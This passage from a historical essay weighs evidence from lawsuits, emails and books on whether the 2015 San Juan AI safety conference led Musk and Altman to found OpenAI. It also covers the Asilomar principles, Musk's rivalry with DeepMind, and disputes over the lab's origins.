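One speaker, most likely Tegmark, says it was "really quite moving" to watch people who had thought each other crazy sit down over lunch and wine and find each other reasonable. The story is plausible, since GiveWell and others noted in 2015 how little contact there had been between the two groups. But no one in the episode names a person who changed their mind, or an argument that changed it. The host, Gregory Warner, also simplifies the sides by putting Hassabis among the "AI hopefuls" and Musk among the "AI worried", although Hassabis had helped organise a conference on AI's risks as well as its benefits.

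The account of the gift has also changed. A speaker who could be Tegmark or Warner says that Musk stood up at the end and promised $10 million. Tegmark's book is more reliable here because he wrote it eight years earlier and explains why Musk did not mention a figure.

A more serious mistake concerns what the participants agreed to. Warner asks whether they committed to avoiding a race to build AI. Someone, evidently Tegmark, answers, "For sure, for sure," and adds that they "even signed something". He then reads out a principle headed "Race Avoidance", under which teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

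That text comes from the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, and Tegmark describes in his own book how FLI produced them. Lucas Perry of FLI read dozens of reports on AI and collected the opinions in them. He and his colleagues condensed these into a list, then revised it with comments from the people they had invited to Asilomar. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles again. FLI then surveyed everyone present and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

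Warner calls them the Asilomar principles but never says that Asilomar was a different conference. He says that Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, later head of its rival Anthropic, signed although they "couldn't make it down to Puerto Rico". But Amodei is in the group photograph from Asilomar, where the participants settled the text.

Tegmark had begun to blend the two meetings much earlier. In *Life 3.0* he summarizes the 2015 letter as a call for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", which is the wording of the first Asilomar principle. The letter itself is a call for "robust and beneficial" AI and contains no promise about how companies would compete.

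He tells Warner that it is "very depressing" to see how some of the principles have aged, and complains that companies have given in to competitive pressure. By 2025 he had a reason to remember a promise, because that story is neater if everyone agreed not to race before the race began. But OpenAI had existed for more than a year when the Asilomar participants approved the principle, and some of the people who signed it already worked for rival laboratories.

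## Did the conference lead to OpenAI?

In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz connects the San Juan conference to the founding of OpenAI, but it is unclear how strong a connection he claims. His newspaper articles explain OpenAI without the conference, and the publisher describes OpenAI on the book's web page only as "a new lab founded by Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk." The conference could have caused OpenAI's founding or brought some of the founders together, or Musk could simply have attended when he was already heading toward founding the lab.

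The evidence favours the most modest version of the claim that the conference led to OpenAI. By January 2015, Musk had been worrying for a year about Google's control of advanced AI. Sam Altman, who had not attended the conference, came up with the plan for OpenAI that spring.

### The order of events

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, accusing OpenAI, its chief executive Altman and its president Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business. The case made many of their early emails public. Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, gave his version of the founding in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). The journalist Hayden Field describes the emails and other trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, the source of the magazine article on Readly, is useful for the years before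 2015.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Musk meets Hassabis and invests $5 million in DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, although Musk has tried to stop the sale |
| 2–5 January 2015 | San Juan conference |
| Early March 2015 | Altman asks Musk to help with an open letter to the US government |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests starting an AI laboratory |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan |
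| Summer 2015 | Altman hosts a private dinner that Musk attends; Musk and Larry Page argue about AI (Isaacson puts the argument in 2013) |
| August 2015 | DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI |

Nearly five months passed between the San Juan conference and Altman's suggestion. That was long enough for the conference to have influenced him, but someone would have had to pass its ideas on to him.

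### Musk and DeepMind before San Juan

Isaacson writes that Musk bought his stake in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing", after Hassabis had warned him about superintelligent machines. A few weeks after that warning, Musk described the company to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and may have helped draw Google's attention to it. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, he turned to Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* also reports, and tried to buy the company himself. Hassabis chose Google, which paid between $400 million and $650 million, according to an article on Digitpatrox.

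Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) tells the story from closer to Hassabis's perspective. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter about the rejected bid a year later, which would be about the time of the conference. Musk also denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

Nosek was in San Juan too, according to the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies. So the two men who had tried to keep DeepMind from Google spent a long weekend at the same resort as DeepMind's three founders and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Tegmark reports no friction between them. They may have behaved well, or the sessions may have given them little reason to quarrel, since none of the five sessions was about which company should build AGI, the question that had divided Musk from Hassabis.

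Musk's lawyers traced OpenAI back to that dispute. They wrote that after the sale he began hosting dinners on "ways to counter Google and promote AI safety", and that he took his concerns to President Obama in 2015. Their account of the founding left out San Juan and the $10 million he gave FLI. A large gift to safety research would have helped them present Musk as a sincere donor whom Altman had deceived, so they probably left it out because they didn't see it as part of how OpenAI began.

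### Who was in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute posted the founders' announcement on its website the day OpenAI launched. The post, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), names 19 people, counting staff, advisers, co-chairs and individual donors. Only two, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, are in the San Juan booklet. Those missing from it include Altman, Brockman, the donors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and the other seven research and engineering staff.

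Sutskever was an important exception. He became research director, and Musk called him "the most crucial recruit" in a September 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk said that Sutskever changed his mind several times about leaving Google, and that Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him. The conference at least gave Musk and Sutskever a chance to meet. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had admired Musk early on as an entrepreneur (Fortune, 2026), though SpaceX and Tesla would be enough to explain that without the conference.

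The emails contain no sign that Musk and Sutskever had settled anything in San Juan. On 11 December, the day OpenAI was announced, Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, so Sutskever was undecided until the last few hours. If he and Musk had discussed a new laboratory eleven months earlier, neither seems to have mentioned it since.

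The conference may also have led to OpenAI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sat on the panel in Musk's session. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Altman as having once claimed that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI." The claim carries weight because Altman proposed the laboratory. But Altman wasn't at the conference, and he didn't need it to come across Yudkowsky's ideas, since Yudkowsky had been writing about AGI for years.

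### Altman's proposal

Altman first approached Musk about regulation. According to Musk's lawyers, Altman asked in early March for help with an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI for safety, and the two began looking for people to sign it. Altman may have taken the idea of an open letter from FLI, which had released its own two months earlier, but he did not take the call for regulation from FLI.

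On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If someone was going to do it, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a concentrated effort by the best people, like the one that built the atomic bomb. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation."

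A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. He wanted to begin with seven to ten people in a spare building belonging to Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. He proposed five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and suggested delaying the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

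Altman also arranged the dinner that summer. Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) opens its first chapter with it, as a group of men gather at Altman's invitation and Musk arrives late.

The San Juan conference may have made it a little easier for Altman to recruit AI researchers, because it had helped make safety a respectable subject among them. But that would have helped any new laboratory that advertised its concern for safety.

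Musk's priorities changed quickly. He agreed to Altman's plan a week before FLI announced the first grants from his gift on about 1 July, without waiting to see what the research would produce. In 2016, by his lawyers' figures, he gave OpenAI more than $15 million, more than his whole pledge to FLI. By November 2015 he had come to see DeepMind as an opponent, and he suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind" because it would be "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach."

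### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gave a much simpler explanation when the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word meant someone who favours humans over the digital beings that might come after them. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine as long as AI survived.

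Musk has told this story many times, and accounts differ on when the argument happened. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. In court, Musk dated it to 2015. Metz and his newspaper colleagues place it at a party in July 2015, and *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025) also describes the two men arguing bitterly that summer.

A July date would contradict Musk's explanation, because he had already agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June. The insult might then have hardened his resolve, but it couldn't have persuaded him. If the argument happened in 2013, the insult could have been one of his reasons, but it would have come well before San Juan. The story may also combine several conversations, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house.

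Musk said in his deposition that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever agreed to join OpenAI. By that account, their friendship seems to have survived two or three years of disagreement about human extinction and ended over the hiring of Sutskever.

### Who takes the credit

Musk and his lawyers have given slightly different accounts. In the complaint, the lawyers say that Altman pretended to share Musk's fears, "courted" him despite his reluctance, and persuaded him to support the idea of a non-profit. That account suits a fraud claim. Musk took more of the credit when he testified, according to the headline of Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. The emails fit the complaint better on this point, since Altman made the proposal and Musk at first replied with three or four words of encouragement.

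In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) describes Musk as one of several people who worked "to help launch" the laboratory. Altman gave him more credit in a private text in February 2023, according to Fortune (2026): "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company at the time, so he had a reason to flatter him, but the emails support his claim. Brockman's draft announcement in November 2015 put the funding at $100 million. Musk replied that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. Musk's lawyers say he also chose the name OpenAI.

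Altman testified in May 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that the attempt looked hopeless (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). This agrees with what he wrote in 2015, before the lawsuit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, from evidence filed before the trial, that he and Musk came together in 2015 because they wanted to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Both men were thinking about a rival company, and neither appears to have credited the San Juan conference.

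The verdict doesn't settle who had the idea. The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit company, and that he sued too late. Musk said he would appeal.

### Hassabis and the meeting at SpaceX

Mallaby traces Hassabis's grievance about how OpenAI began to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board that Musk hosted at SpaceX in August 2015. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith, but they listened to its plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. Four months later, both were backing OpenAI.

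The emails make Musk's conduct look worse than if he had changed his mind after the SpaceX meeting. He had already agreed in June to help set up a competitor, so he was listening to DeepMind's confidential plans as a future rival. But this also means he didn't get the idea from the meeting, where at most he learned how far ahead DeepMind was. The charge against Hoffman is weaker because the emails don't show when he joined the project.

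Mallaby's sources are good evidence of what Hassabis felt, but weaker evidence of what Musk intended. According to Penguin Random House, Mallaby drew on long interviews with Hassabis, as well as on Sutskever and Mustafa Suleyman, who had since fallen out with Hassabis. Mallaby's judgment that Musk didn't want anyone to build AI if he couldn't build it himself is close to what an angry rival would think.

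Hassabis also lost his larger hope of gathering the best scientists in a single secluded project to build superintelligence carefully. Mallaby titles the chapter on OpenAI's founding "Out of Eden". Altman also compared his plan to the Manhattan Project in his first email, but he was proposing a second project that would beat Hassabis's.

### Did OpenAI break the peace?

Some attendees of the San Juan conference, including Yudkowsky, came to think that OpenAI's founding wrecked the cooperation that had begun there. They reasoned that a laboratory with a clear lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous, but loses that freedom when a competitor is close behind. DeepMind had the lead in 2015. Its founders had joined the conference committee and let Musk onto their safety board. After OpenAI was founded that December, they had reason to regret telling outsiders anything.

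Yudkowsky and Soares, who were both in San Juan, regard some of the effects of their institute, MIRI, "with ambivalence or regret". These include its part in introducing Hassabis and Shane Legg to DeepMind's first major funder.

The founders argued that Google needed a counterweight. If nobody could stop AI, as Altman believed, leaving it to Google meant trusting one company with enormous power. Brockman hoped OpenAI could be "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", and wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. Musk was more combative, writing in February 2016 that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", whose philosophy he described as "one mind to rule the world".

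OpenAI's founders also had to answer the charge that sharing AI widely might make it more dangerous. In January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the released emails raised this concern with Musk. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk answered, "Yup." They thus conceded a good deal to the critic, which makes OpenAI look more like an ordinary competitor than its name suggested.

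The critics probably overstate how much of an agreement there was to break. The San Juan letter contained no promise about competition, and companies had been competing for AI researchers well before 2015. Mallaby reports that Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. FLI was friendly enough to OpenAI to repost its announcement, and Musk and Hassabis both came to FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017. But the critics are right about the safety board. It was where DeepMind told a powerful sceptic its plans, and a letter calling for research could not replace it.

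The counterweight argument also has a weakness. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed that Hassabis might create one, but warned that Musk could become a dictator himself if he got the control he was demanding. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February. OpenAI became a serious rival to Google only after it took on the commercial incentives that Altman's June 2015 plan had tried to keep out.
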